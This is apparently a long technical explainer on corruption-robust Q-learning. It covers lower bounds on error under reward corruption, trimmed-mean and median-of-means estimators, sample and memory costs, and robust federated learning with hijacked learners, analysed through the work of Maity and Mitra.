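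The trimmed mean treats the tens as outliers and estimates 0, which is right in A and wrong by 1 in B. Ordinary Q-learning averages all the rewards and settles at 1, which is right in B and wrong by 1 in A. Its error in A is this small only because the false rewards are modest. If the adversary sent a million instead of 10, ordinary Q-learning would settle at 100,000, and the trimmed mean would still give 0.

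Only evidence from outside the corrupted stream can distinguish the two problems. For example, if someone verified 300 rewards by hand, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one 10 in problem B and no chance of finding one in problem A.

The ambiguity can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose the learner has a second action that always gives a reward of 0.05, which is worth 0.5 in the long run. This action is better than the first in A but worse in B, so a learner that commits to either action loses 0.5 in one of the problems.

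A rare reward of size v and probability p adds pv to the mean and about pv² to the variance. If the variance is at most σ², v can be at most about σ/√p, and the rare reward adds at most about σ√p to the mean. The adversary can fake such a reward only if p is no larger than about ε, so it can hide a difference of at most about σ√ε this way, using rewards of size σ/√ε. In the example σ is about 1, so the rare reward is 10 and the hidden difference is 0.1.

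### The proof in the paper

Maity and Mitra use a symmetrical version. In both problems the honest reward is 0 except with probability ε/(4(1−ε)), when it is σ/√ε in one problem and −σ/√ε in the other. The means are therefore ±σ√ε/(4(1−ε)).

The adversary chooses false rewards that make the two problems look identical to the learner. In the problem with positive rewards, half of the false rewards are −σ/√ε, a quarter are σ/√ε and a quarter are 0. In the other problem, the adversary swaps the signs. In both problems, the learner sees σ/√ε and −σ/√ε with probability ε/2 each, and 0 with probability 1−ε.

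The proof extends the result from rewards to Q-values by contradiction. With a single state and action, Q* is the mean reward divided by 1−γ. If a method estimated Q* too accurately in both problems, multiplying its output by 1−γ would give a more accurate estimate of the mean reward than the identical data allow. The factor 1/(1−γ) appears because the learner returns to the same state forever.

The constants in the theorem could be larger. For any data set, the estimate must be at least σ√ε/4 away from one of the two means, and the data have the same distribution in both problems. The probabilities of an error this large in the two problems therefore add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The same construction gives c = 1/4 with probability 1/2. Maity and Mitra get smaller constants because they use the more general Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, which also covers distributions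 that are similar but not identical.

A considerable gap remains between this limit and the algorithms' guarantees. The upper bounds contain the constant C, which Maity and Mitra set to about 100 in their experiments. "Near-optimal" here means that the upper and lower bounds depend on ε, σ and γ in the same way, but they can still differ by a factor of several hundred.

The two-problem argument is much older than its use in Q-learning. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the general rule that the adversary can make two honest distributions look identical if their total variation distance is at most ε/(1−ε). For problems A and B, the distance is 0.01, which is just below the limit of about 0.0101.

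According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), the best achievable error in such problems is the larger of the best possible error on clean data and the largest difference in answers that the adversary can hide. In the one-state problem, ignoring constants, the first is σ/√M for M rewards and the second is σ√ε. They are equal when M is 1/ε. If one reward in a hundred is false, the learner therefore gains a lot from its first hundred rewards but little from many thousands more.

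### Rewards without noise

The lower bound is proportional to σ, so it is zero if honest rewards never vary. In that case, the median of a state-action pair's rewards is exact once most of them are honest, and from then on the learner runs ordinary Q-learning with correct rewards.

This works for any ε below one half, but the learner has to wait longer for a safe majority as ε approaches one half. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of rewards per pair that keeps the chance of a false majority below one in 10,000.

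| Share of false rewards | Rewards needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 461 |
| 0.49 | about 46,000 |

The trimmed mean is exact here too, because both its cut-offs equal the true reward. But its formula applies only when less than 1/16 of the rewards are false.

The learner has to know that its rewards are noise-free. In the example, the median of the data is 0, which is correct in problem A but differs from the mean in problem B. A reward can vary even when the sensor is perfect. If a robot earns 1 for reaching a charging station, and driving forward gets it there nine times out of ten, the uncorrupted reward for driving forward is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0.

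### Rewards with a known range

Maity and Mitra (2024) conjectured that an error of order r̄√ε is unavoidable even if all uncorrupted rewards lie between −r̄ and r̄. They argued that a problem with one state and one action reduces to estimating a mean, for which earlier work had shown that an error of order σ√ε is unavoidable, where σ is the standard deviation. They replaced σ with r̄ because rewards in this range can have a standard deviation as large as r̄.

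That substitution doesn't work. To hide a difference of σ√ε, the adversary needs a problem whose uncorrupted rewards are occasionally as large as σ/√ε. With σ = r̄ and ε = 0.01, that is 10r̄, but rewards can't exceed r̄. A rare reward capped at r̄ adds only about εr̄ to the mean.

The next table applies the two-problem argument with γ = 0.9. In the middle column, honest rewards have a standard deviation of at most 1, so the rare reward can grow as ε shrinks. In the last column, honest rewards lie between 0 and 10, so the rare reward is always 10.

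| ε | Unavoidable error, standard deviation at most 1 | Unavoidable error, rewards between 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.000001 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

A learner that knows the range can come close to the errors in the last column by using the clipped average described earlier. False rewards then shift the mean by at most 10ε, so with enough data the error in the Q-value is at most twice the number in that column. The 2024 conjecture is therefore false for bounded rewards. Maity and Mitra's 2026 lower bound still holds because it covers every reward distribution with standard deviation at most σ, including those with rare and very large rewards.

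The 2024 algorithm also does better on bounded rewards than its theorem shows. Once the trimmed mean has cut-offs, they lie within the range of honest rewards. The false rewards and the honest ones beyond the cut-offs together make up a share of order ε of all rewards, and clipping leaves each off by at most 2r̄. The O(ε) error floor in the paper's abstract is therefore correct for bounded rewards.

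Other knowledge about honest rewards helps in the same way. If their fourth moment is bounded, the rare-reward argument gives a hidden difference of order ε^(3/4), between the two cases above. If the noise is known to be normal, an adversary with ε = 0.01 cannot hide a difference in means of more than about 0.025σ. The median is then off by at most about 0.013σ, half that difference, and no method can guarantee a smaller error. The corresponding figure for problems A and B was 0.05σ.

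### When the adversary can choose its moments

The lower bound doesn't depend on the minimum visitation probability λmin. As Maity and Mitra point out, an adversary under Huber contamination chooses the corrupted rewards but not when they occur, so it cannot target a rarely visited state-action pair.

An adversary that can choose which steps to corrupt may concentrate all its false rewards on the rarest state-action pair. In 1,200 steps the two-room robot crosses from B about 100 times, so with ε at 0.01 the adversary's 12 false rewards can make up about 12 per cent of the rewards for that crossing. In general, the adversary can corrupt up to a share ε/λmin of the rarest pair's rewards.

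The two-problem argument then applies with ε/λmin in place of ε. For rewards with finite variance, the unavoidable error in the mean reward of the rarest pair rises from order σ√ε to order σ√(ε/λmin). For the robot, that is a factor of about 3.5. For rewards in a known range, the error rises by a factor of 1/λmin, which is 12 for the robot.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proved a lower bound of this kind for learners that work from a fixed data set. The adversary inspects the data and can replace any fraction ε of the records. With n state-action pairs and episodes of H steps, no method can guarantee that its policy's total reward will fall short of the best by less than order n·H·ε.

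Suppose there are 1,000 state-action pairs with equal amounts of data, rewards are 0 or 1, and one record in 10,000 is false. An adversary that concentrates on a single pair can falsify a tenth of that pair's rewards and raise their average from 0.5 to 0.6. The data cannot distinguish this from a true mean of 0.6. If another action has a mean reward of 0.55, choosing either action may therefore lose 0.05 in reward at every step. Under Huber contamination, the same share of false rewards could shift the average by no more than about 0.0001.

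Planning the data collection in advance does not avoid this, because some pair always receives at most 1/n of the data. Zhang and colleagues note that the adversary can do the same damage without seeing the data set, by changing only rewards and knowing only how often each pair appears. A learner that is still collecting data has an advantage because it can try a rare action more often.

The pattern extends beyond the tabular setting. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a lower bound for offline learning in which the unavoidable loss grows as data coverage worsens.

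Maity and Mitra's two asynchronous guarantees do not apply to such an adversary, since both proofs require the share of false rewards to be about ε for every pair. The learner could set the trimmed mean to allow for a share of ε/λmin instead, but that share must stay below 1/16, so ε can be at most about 0.005 for the robot. If ε reaches λmin/2, about 0.042 for the robot, the adversary can falsify half of the rarest pair's rewards. It can then make any two values look equally plausible, and the error has no limit. The 2024 guarantee for synchronous sampling avoids this problem because its adversary attacks whole rounds, so every pair has the same share of false rewards.

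Batching creates a further weakness, because BR-Async-Q starts each epoch with empty lists. In the earlier example with a million steps, there were 277 epochs, and the robot visited each rare pair about 300 times per epoch. An adversary with ε = 0.001 can falsify 1,000 rewards. If it waits until the last three epochs, it can falsify every reward for one rare pair in those epochs, which determine about 87 per cent of that pair's final entry. The clipping threshold limits the damage only loosely. Robust Async-Q keeps each pair's whole history, so the same 1,000 false rewards would be mixed with more than 80,000 uncorrupted ones.

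False rewards can also cluster without any adversary. A sensor might fail only in the doorway between the two rooms, or fake reviews might all concern one product. If the robot's sensor gives a false reading on 12 per cent of its crossings from B and works perfectly elsewhere, its overall error rate is only 1 per cent. A designer who sets ε from this rate will underestimate the corruption by a factor of 12 for the one pair where it occurs.

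## What robustness costs in samples, memory and prior knowledge

Even when corrupted rewards are spread evenly across all state-action pairs, the robust algorithms need long runs before their guarantees apply. One example is a small problem with 50 state-action pairs, a minimum visitation probability λmin of 0.01, a run of T = 1,000,000 steps and a failure probability δ of 0.05.

### The shortest useful run

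Robust Async-Q, which updates the table at every step from each pair's full reward history, sets all reward estimates to zero during its burn-in. Maity and Mitra give the length of this phase as

104/(3·λmin) · log(8nT/δ₁)

where n is the number of pairs and δ₁ = δ/(4T). The first factor is about 3,467 and the logarithm about 38, so the burn-in lasts about 132,000 steps, or 13 per cent of the run.

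Robust Async-RAQ, the version for rewards of unknown scale, needs a much smaller δ₁ and therefore has a longer burn-in. The burn-in takes about 760,000 steps when the parameter p is 5. When p is 10, it takes about 1.24 million steps, so the run ends before the learner has changed any Q-table entry.

Constants in proofs are usually loose, because they come from inequalities that must hold for every problem. Chernoff's inequality is sharper here than the one in the proof. It shows that about 45,000 steps are enough to visit every state-action pair the required number of times, with a 2.5 per cent chance of failure.

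The trimmed mean is a bigger obstacle. For Huber contamination, Maity and Mitra trim a share of 12ε + 152·log(8/δ₁)/M from each end of a history of M rewards. The cut-offs exist only if this share is below one half, which requires about 8,100 rewards when ε is 0.01. Collecting that many for the rarest state-action pair takes about 811,000 steps, and only about 1,300 are available when the burn-in ends. A practical user would trim less, as the classical trimmed mean does.

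On a real trajectory, the learner also discards most of its data. With these values of T and δ, it keeps one sample in every 26 mixing times. In one of Maity and Mitra's simulations, the mixing time is about 10 steps, which would leave about 3,850 samples out of a million. Only kept samples count towards the burn-in, so a run would have to last about 49 million steps to get past it. The learner could probably avoid some of this waste by adding the discarded rewards to its histories and skipping only the table updates. The model assumes that reward noise and corruption are independent from step to step, so the discarded rewards are as informative about the means as the kept ones.

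BR-Async-Q, which updates the table once per epoch, has no burn-in, but its theorem sets a minimum run length:

T ≥ K · (64/λmin) · log(8nT/δ), with K = 2·log T/(1−γ) epochs

T appears on both sides, so finding the minimum takes trial and error. For γ = 0.9 it is about 62 million steps, divided into 359 epochs of about 172,000. The rarest pair then yields about 1,700 rewards per epoch, again too few for the trimming formula, which requires about 11,000 when ε is 0.01. Meeting both requirements would take roughly half a billion steps.

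### Rates compared with ordinary Q-learning

The table shows how the number of steps needed to reduce the sampling error to x grows as problems get harder, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its last column uses λmin = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. The sharpest rate for ordinary asynchronous Q-learning comes from Li and colleagues, who assume clean rewards between 0 and 1.

| Method | Steps needed | Relative to ordinary Q-learning |
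|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1/(λmin · (1−γ)⁴ · x²) | 1 |
| BR-Async-Q | 1/(λmin · (1−γ)⁵ · x²) | 10 |
| Robust Async-Q | 1/(λmin³ · (1−γ)⁵ · x²) | 100,000 |

These are ratios of upper bounds, and the factor of 100,000 probably says more about the proof for Robust Async-Q than about the algorithm.

Correlated data widens the gap between ordinary Q-learning and Robust Async-Q. For ordinary Q-learning, the mixing time adds a number of steps of order (mixing time)/(λmin(1−γ)), regardless of how accurate the table has to be. With a mixing time of 10, that adds about 10,000 steps to the 100 million needed for an accuracy of 0.1. For Robust Async-Q, the mixing time multiplies the total number of steps needed.

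In the worst case, the number of samples ordinary Q-learning needs grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the horizon. Li and colleagues proved this for the standard constant and shrinking step sizes, using a problem with four states and two actions. This happens because the update takes the maximum of the estimated action values. When two actions are equally good, the larger of their noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the update carries that overestimate back to earlier states.

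### Memory and computing time

Ordinary Q-learning stores one number per state-action pair and discards each reward after using it, but Robust Async-Q keeps every reward. At 8 bytes per reward, learning a table of 50 numbers takes about 8 megabytes of storage for a million rewards and 8 gigabytes for a billion.

The algorithm also sorts the visited pair's history at every step. By the end of the million-step run, an average history holds 20,000 rewards, and sorting it from scratch takes roughly 290,000 operations, whereas ordinary Q-learning compares a handful of actions. A search tree that keeps the rewards in order, along with their partial sums, would cut this to a few dozen operations but would not save memory. Maity and Mitra suggest replacing the histories with estimators that process rewards one at a time and keep only a summary, but nobody has yet analysed how much this would reduce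 accuracy in Q-learning.

BR-Async-Q empties its lists after every epoch and sorts once per epoch. In the 62-million-step run it holds about 344,000 numbers at a time, half of them rewards and half future values, while Robust Async-Q would end up holding 62 million. Because a plain average of the future values gives the same result as the clipped one, a running total for each pair could replace the stored future values.

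### What the user must know in advance

Both algorithms take the corruption fraction ε, or an upper limit on it, as an input. An upper limit replaces ε in the error bound. The error floor in that bound grows with the square root of the input value, so a limit four times too high doubles the floor.

The practical penalty can be larger. In the earlier shop example, where one visitor in five spends 10, the estimate stays near the true mean of 2 if ε is set to 0.01, because the Huber version then trims 12 per cent at each end. If ε is set to 0.02, it trims 24 per cent at each end, which removes all the purchases and drops the estimate to 0. No cut-offs exist once the stated ε reaches 1/24, or about 4 per cent, so a cautious user cannot enter 10 per cent to be safe.

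If ε is understated, the theorem's guarantee no longer applies, but the error may do less harm. A learner configured for 1 per cent false rewards that trims 12 per cent at each end can limit the effect of a larger share of false rewards. Maity and Mitra leave open whether a robust Q-learner could work without any knowledge of ε.

Robust Async-Q uses λmin to set its step size, burn-in and threshold, and BR-Async-Q uses it to set its threshold and epoch length. The learner could estimate λmin by counting visits, though Maity and Mitra know of no finite-time analysis of this, even for clean rewards. The step size in Li and colleagues' theorem for ordinary Q-learning also depends on λmin, so robustness doesn't add this requirement. On correlated data, however, robustness adds the need to know the mixing time. Methods exist for estimating the mixing time from a trajectory, but the error bounds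 treat it as known.

### Simulations with very large false rewards

Maity and Mitra's first test of ordinary Q-learning used a grid world with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.5 and mean rewards between 0 and 10. The adversary added −10,000 to each reward it corrupted. The learner took 250,000 steps with a constant step size of 0.1, and Maity and Mitra averaged the error over the last 1 per cent of steps and over 50 runs. The last column below gives the calculated error that would remain if the step size shrank over time.

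| Share of false rewards | Measured error | Error with a shrinking step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 566 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 956 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 1,172 | 200 |

No true value in this problem exceeds 20, so even the last column shows a serious failure. But the constant step size makes ordinary Q-learning look much worse, because one false reward lowers an entry by 1,000 and the error measure is the largest error among 100 entries.

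The attack also lowers the mean reward of every state-action pair by the same amount, which does not change the ranking of the actions once the Q-table converges. The measured errors are therefore weak evidence of how much performance is lost.

In this grid world, with the same step size and attack, Robust Async-Q's error curves essentially matched those of ordinary Q-learning on clean rewards. A run of 25 million steps on correlated data gave similar results. The test of Robust Async-RAQ is harder to interpret. Its printed step size is 0.001/t at step t, and these steps sum to only about 0.02 over a billion updates, so a table that starts at zero would barely change. Either the formula is a misprint or the test provides almost no evidence about the algorithm.

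The version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adds larger problems, with up to 100 states, 50 actions and γ = 0.9. In one test with heavy-tailed rewards and no adversary, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated substantially, while Robust Async-Q remained stable.

The same appendix covers three small standard tasks. In FrozenLake the learner crosses a grid without falling into holes, in CliffWalking it walks past a cliff, and in Taxi it picks up and drops off a passenger. The adversary attacks only the most informative event in each task, with a probability of 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

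| Task | Honest rewards | False reward |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 | −10 to −10⁹ for reaching the goal |
| CliffWalking | −1 per step, −100 for falling off the cliff | 10 to 100,000 for falling |
| Taxi | −1 per step, 20 for a correct drop-off, −10 for an illegal one | −10 to −1,000,000 for a correct drop-off |

Training lasted 80,000 or 90,000 episodes. Rewards observed during training are a poor guide to performance, because corruption can make them look high even when the learner keeps falling off the cliff. Maity and Mitra therefore froze the table at intervals and evaluated its greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest entry, under uncorrupted rewards. In FrozenLake, the policy from Robust Async-Q stayed closer to the optimum than the one from ordinary Q-learning.

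The theory does not cover these tests. At a corruption fraction of 10 per cent, its formula requires trimming more than 100 per cent of the data at each end, so the runs must have trimmed less.

The July 2026 simulations of BR-Async-Q used a grid world with 100 states, 40 actions, γ = 0.5 and mean rewards up to 10. False rewards were −10⁶ or −10⁸, and false state readings were random states. Maity and Mitra report that BR-Async-Q converged to a neighbourhood of Q*, while ordinary Q-learning was highly vulnerable. They tested corruption fractions from 0.001 to 0.02 and also 0.2, which is again too high for the trimming formula.

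One experiment compared epochs of 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 steps. The grid has 4,000 state-action pairs, so even the longest epoch averages only 2.5 rewards per pair, and at least 8 per cent of pairs get none. The theorem would require nearly 7 million steps per epoch. A trimmed mean cannot filter out a false reward when it has only two or three rewards to work with, so if these runs followed the published algorithm, the clipping threshold must have provided most of the protection.

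A corrupted reward of −10⁶ is also easy to spot when uncorrupted rewards are around 10. Discarding any reward larger than 1,000 in magnitude would stop nearly all of these attacks, but both papers compare their algorithms only with ordinary Q-learning. A harder test, based on the lower bound, would use corrupted rewards of about σ/√ε, where σ is the standard deviation of uncorrupted rewards. For a variance of 5 and ε = 0.01, that is about 22, which a learner could mistake for a rare uncorrupted reward.

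The short horizon also makes the error floor hard to see. In the first grid world, with a variance of 1 and ε = 0.01, the two-problem argument gives an unavoidable error of 0.05, a tenth of the error of ordinary Q-learning on clean data. The factor 1/(1−γ)² in the bound for false state readings rises from 4 at γ = 0.5 to 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

### From errors in the table to lost reward

Suppose every entry of the table is within x of its true value. The greedy policy may prefer an action whose entry is x too high to one whose entry is x too low, so a single choice gives up at most 2x in long-run value. The policy can repeat the mistake at every step, and discounting limits the total loss to

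2x · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2x/(1−γ)

The loss can reach this limit in the two-room robot example. In room A, the two actions differ in value by 0.8, so an error just above 0.4 in each entry can make staying look better. The robot then collects 10 instead of 18, a loss of 8, which equals 2 × 0.4/0.1.

With an error floor of σ√ε/(1−γ), the formula allows a loss of up to 2σ√ε/(1−γ)². If σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, and we ignore the constants in the floor, the bound is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 2,000 when γ = 0.99. A robot that earns 2 at every step collects a discounted total of only 200 when γ = 0.99, so a bound of 2,000 guarantees nothing.

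The loss is smaller if the reward estimates converge. If the final error in each estimate is at most b, the greedy policy becomes optimal for a problem whose rewards are off by at most b. These errors change the value of any policy by at most b/(1−γ), so the loss is at most 2b/(1−γ). With b = σ√ε, the two figures fall to 2 and 20. Robust Async-Q comes close to this case once its histories are long. BR-Async-Q starts new lists in every epoch, so an adversary could push its estimates in different directions from one epoch to the next.

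### Reward lost while learning

These guarantees apply to the table at the end of training. During training, the behaviour policy chooses the actions, and it has to keep trying bad ones. The two-room robot's behaviour policy earns about 1.58 per step, compared with 2 for staying in B, so over a million steps of training it earns about 417,000 less reward than it would by staying in B.

A separate line of research tries to limit this loss. It measures regret, the learner's total shortfall against the best policy over T episodes, and gives the adversary a corruption budget C for all of training. Most of the algorithms explore using optimistic value estimates or eliminate actions that look bad, and are not forms of Q-learning.

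*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019) proves a regret bound in the tabular setting with terms of order C√T and C², where T is the number of episodes and C is the number of corruptions. Regret cannot exceed order T, so the bound is useful only if C is below about √T. In a million episodes, that allows at most 1,000 corruptions, or one per thousand episodes. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still has a squared corruption term in its bound and leaves open whether a linear term is possible.

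*A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) achieves regret of order √T + C for finite tables without knowing C, the total corruption. It measures each episode's corruption by how much the false rewards and transitions change the output of the Bellman operator. A single false reward of a million would therefore add about a million to C, so the analysis assumes bounded corruption. A learner that knows the range of uncorrupted rewards can keep the corruption bounded by clipping observed rewards to that range.

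A regret term proportional to C is the best possible in general. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* proves a lower bound of order d·H·C, where H is the episode length and d is the number of features describing the problem. Its algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. If C is unknown, the user must choose a tolerance in advance. The regret guarantee holds as long as C stays within that tolerance, but a higher tolerance weakens the guarantee, much as overstating ε does in Q-learning.

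If the adversary corrupts a fixed share ε of the T episodes, then C = εT, and the average loss per episode stays at order ε however long the learner trains. This corresponds to the error floor for rewards in a known range.

A robust Q-learner cannot use these exploration methods as they are. A learner with low regret tries bad actions less and less often, which drives λmin towards zero. As λmin shrinks, the sampling-error terms in the bounds for Robust Async-Q and BR-Async-Q grow without limit.

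## Combining several learners when some of them lie

The robust algorithms for a single learner need very long runs. Federated Q-learning collects data faster by running N learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment. A central server combines their summaries into one Q-table and sends it back to the learners.

If every learner is honest, N learners taking T steps each can do about as well as one learner taking NT steps, so a hundred learners reduce the sampling error by a factor of ten. Two papers by Maity and Mitra, from September and October 2026, examine how much of this gain remains when a share ε of the learners may send anything.

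### Why a plain average fails

The simplest server averages the reports. Suppose twenty robots are estimating the future value of an action that leads to room A (worth 18) or room B (worth 20) with equal probability, so the correct answer is 19. If eighteen robots report 19 and two hijacked ones report −1,000,000, the average is about −99,983. An attacker who controls even one robot and knows the other reports can set the average to any number, though a larger fleet requires a larger false report.

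A fixed bias also builds up from one update to the next. In one of Maity and Mitra's simulations, with 2,000 learners, γ = 0.7 and rewards up to about 10, each corrupted learner added a bias of 10,000 to its messages. Two such learners shift the average by 10 in every update, so the table settles about 10/(1−0.7) ≈ 33 away from Q*, and no true value in that problem is much larger than that.

### Median of means

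Robust Fed-Q, the September algorithm, assumes synchronous sampling and honest rewards that never vary. It divides the T steps into K epochs of H steps each. In every epoch:

1. The server sends out the current Q-table, and the learners keep it frozen.
2. For each state-action pair, each honest learner draws H next states and records how often each one occurs.
3. The learner applies the Bellman operator to the frozen table, using these frequencies in place of the true transition probabilities, and reports the result for each pair.
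4. For each pair, the server combines the N reports using the median of means.
5. The server moves each table entry part of the way towards the combined report.

To compute the median of means, the server splits the reports into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. A corrupted learner can affect only its own group's average. If fewer than half of the groups contain a corrupted learner, the median lies between the averages of two groups that don't.

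With two hijacked robots among twenty, five groups of four are enough. If the two are in different groups and both send enormous numbers, the median of the five group averages is the largest of the three from the groups with no hijacked robot, whether the numbers sent are a thousand or 10³⁰.

The damage therefore depends on how much the honest groups differ, which depends on H. In this example, an average of H readings is typically off by about 1/√H.

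| Readings per robot | Typical error of one honest report | Average error caused by the two hijacked robots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.0021 |

A single learner cannot reduce its corruption error in this way, because a share ε of its rewards is false however long it runs. In the federated setting, only the corrupted learners contribute false data. As the honest reports move closer together, a false report can do less harm.

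This only works if the honest learners' rewards are uncorrupted. If every robot had a sensor that returned −100 for 1 per cent of its rewards, all twenty reports would be wrong by about the same amount, and so would their median. Each robot would first have to apply a trimmed mean to its own rewards, which would bring back the single-learner error floor.

### The bound for Robust Fed-Q

Maity and Mitra set the number of epochs K to a constant times log(NT)/(1−γ). With n state-action pairs and rewards between −r̄ and r̄, the largest error in the final table is, with probability at least 1−δ,

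d_K ≤ d₀/(NT) + O( r̄/(1−γ)^(5/2) · √( log(NT) · log(nT/δ) / (NT) ) ) + O( r̄/(1−γ)^(5/2) · √( ε · log(NT) / T ) )

The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the total number of samples, NT, grows. The third term is the error due to corruption. It shrinks as each learner collects more data, but adding learners does not reduce it if the share of corrupted learners stays the same.

The √ε comes from the size of the groups. The number of groups is 8εN + (256/7)·log(2nT/δ), rounded up, so each group in a very large fleet has about 1/(8ε) members. With ε at 0.01, that is about 12, so a group average is only about 3.5 times as accurate as a single report, however large the fleet is. The typical error of a group average is proportional to √ε, and the corrupted learners can shift the median by a fraction of that error by spoiling an eighth of the groups.

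The proof also requires at least two learners per group, which is possible only if ε is below 1/16 and there are many learners. Maity and Mitra's simulation had 10 states, 5 actions, T = 25,000 and δ = 0.05, for which the condition requires about 1,300 learners even if none are corrupted. They used between 50 and 1,000 learners, with a tenth of them corrupted. The formula would give 1,449 groups for 1,000 learners, so the runs must have used fewer groups. Each corrupted learner added 10,000 to its reports. Plain averaging produced large errors, while Robust Fed-Q settled near Q*, and closer to it when there were more learners.

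### Learners that follow their own paths

In Robust Async-Fed-Q, the October algorithm, each learner follows its own behaviour policy and observes one state-action pair per step. Uncorrupted rewards may now be noisy. At each visit to a pair, a learner computes the observed reward plus γ times the best value of the next state in the Q-table, which stays fixed during the epoch. At the end of the epoch, it reports the average of these numbers for each pair, or 0 if it never visited the pair. The server takes the trimmed mean of the N reports for each pair and updates the table once.

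Honest reports now differ in quality, because one robot may have visited a pair 900 times and another only 80. The visit counts are also random, which complicates the proof. Maity and Mitra treat the full list of counts as given. They show that the trimmed mean's guarantee holds for every list in which each learner visited the pair at least ¾·λmin·H times, then average over the lists. Handling every combination of counts separately would mean covering roughly H^N cases, and the allowance for so many cases would cancel the benefit of having N learners.

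The server doesn't need a clipping threshold. At most εN learners are corrupted, so the trimmed mean's cut-offs stay within the range of the honest reports, as they do with bounded rewards. This keeps every table entry at or below r̄/(1−γ) in absolute value.

With probability at least 1−δ, the final error satisfies

d_K ≤ d₀/(NT) + O( r̄/(1−γ)^(5/2) · √( log(NT) · log(nT/δ) / (λmin · N · T) ) ) + O( r̄ · ε/(1−γ)^(5/2) · √( log(1/ε) · log(NT) / (λmin · T) ) )

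Apart from λmin, the main change is that ε√log(1/ε) replaces √ε. This improvement comes from the trimmed mean, not from asynchronous sampling. An honest learner's report is an average of bounded numbers, so it has thin tails, and for thin-tailed data the trimmed mean's corruption error is of this smaller order. Robust Fed-Q should improve in the same way if its server uses the trimmed mean.

The next table gives the corruption error as a fraction of a single honest learner's error, ignoring constants and the other logarithms. The last two columns show the fleet size at which the sampling error falls to the level of the corruption error. Adding learners beyond that size helps little.

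| Share corrupted | Error, median of means | Error, trimmed mean | Useful fleet, median of means | Useful fleet, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.087 | 20 | 130 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0026 | 1,000 | 145,000 |

The trimmed mean also needs many learners. For the two-room problem with a million steps and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires at least 46. But when ε is 0.01, the trimming formula produces usable cut-offs only with about 1,250 learners. The formula also requires ε to be below 1/16, although the corruption model allows any share below one half.

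### The error no server can avoid

Maity and Mitra proved that an error of order r̄·ε/((1−γ)√T) is unavoidable, even if the learners send the server all their raw rewards. As in the single-learner lower bound, the proof uses two one-state problems that produce the same data. Honest rewards are normally distributed with the same variance in both problems but slightly different means. Each learner is corrupted with probability ε, and a corrupted learner sends an invented list of T rewards. If the means are close enough, the invented lists make the two problems indistinguishable, so any method makes an error of this order in at least one of them with probability at least 1/4.

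For example, if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, each learner has 10,000 rewards, and ε is 0.01, the corrupted learners can hide a difference of about 0.00025 between the two means. An adversary who falsified 1 per cent of a single learner's rewards could hide a difference 100 times as large.

The main text of the October paper gives this lower bound without λmin and describes proving a version with it as ongoing work, but an appendix contains such a proof. It uses one state and two actions, and the behaviour policy picks the informative action with probability λmin. Each learner then has only about λmin·T useful rewards, so the bound becomes r̄·ε/((1−γ)√(λmin·T)). The proof appears complete, so the main text seems out of date on this point.

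The upper and lower bounds then depend on T and λmin in the same way, and on ε in nearly the same way. They still differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ)^(3/2), which is about 32 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.99.

### When no learner sees everything

Maity and Mitra extend the algorithm to learners that can each visit only some of the state-action pairs. In a real warehouse, for example, some robots may never enter the cold store. For each pair, the server combines reports only from the learners that can visit it.

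Honest learners must then be a majority of those covering each state-action pair. If only three of twenty robots enter the cold store and two of those three are hijacked, the server cannot recover the true values there, even though 90 per cent of the fleet is honest. The theorem assumes that at most a share ε of the learners covering any pair are corrupted. The trimming formula again requires ε to be below 1/16, and the large number of learners it requires must cover every pair.

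The error bound has the same form as before, but N is now the number of learners covering the least-covered pair, and λmin is the smallest share of steps that any learner spends on a pair it covers. Specialisation can tighten the bound. If each learner covers a fifth of the pairs and visits those five times as often, each pair has a fifth as many reports, but each report is based on five times as much data. The sampling term stays the same, and the corruption term falls by a factor of √5.

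The server also needs accurate lists of which learners cover which pairs, because the algorithm takes these lists as input. If the server relied on the learners to report their own coverage, hijacked robots could claim to work in the cold store and outvote the robots that do work there.

### How often the learners communicate

The learners contact the server once per epoch, so the number of communication rounds grows only with log(NT)/(1−γ). With N = 2,000 learners and γ = 0.9, increasing T from a million steps to a billion raises the number of rounds by about a third. According to Maity and Mitra, earlier methods for asynchronous sampling needed a number of rounds proportional to either T or N.

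In an experiment with a fixed amount of data, the error was lowest at about 40 rounds. With fewer rounds, the table had too few updates to approach Q*, and with more, each epoch was too short to give accurate reports.

### Experiments with thousands of learners

The main simulations in the October paper used a grid world with 100 states and 50 actions. With 1 per cent of the learners corrupted, Robust Async-Fed-Q's final error was about 0.01. When the server used a plain average instead, corrupting 0.1 per cent of the learners was enough to make the table useless.

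Maity and Mitra also compared four attacks, each with 5 of 2,000 learners corrupted. The corrupted learners always sent −10⁶ in the first attack, −10 times the honest average in the second, and the honest average plus one standard deviation in the third. In the fourth, they sent whichever of −10⁶ and 10⁶ would do more damage at that moment. The four error curves were almost identical. But with so few corrupted learners, the theory predicts a sampling error at least three times as large as the corruption error, so these runs could hardly have shown which attack is worst.

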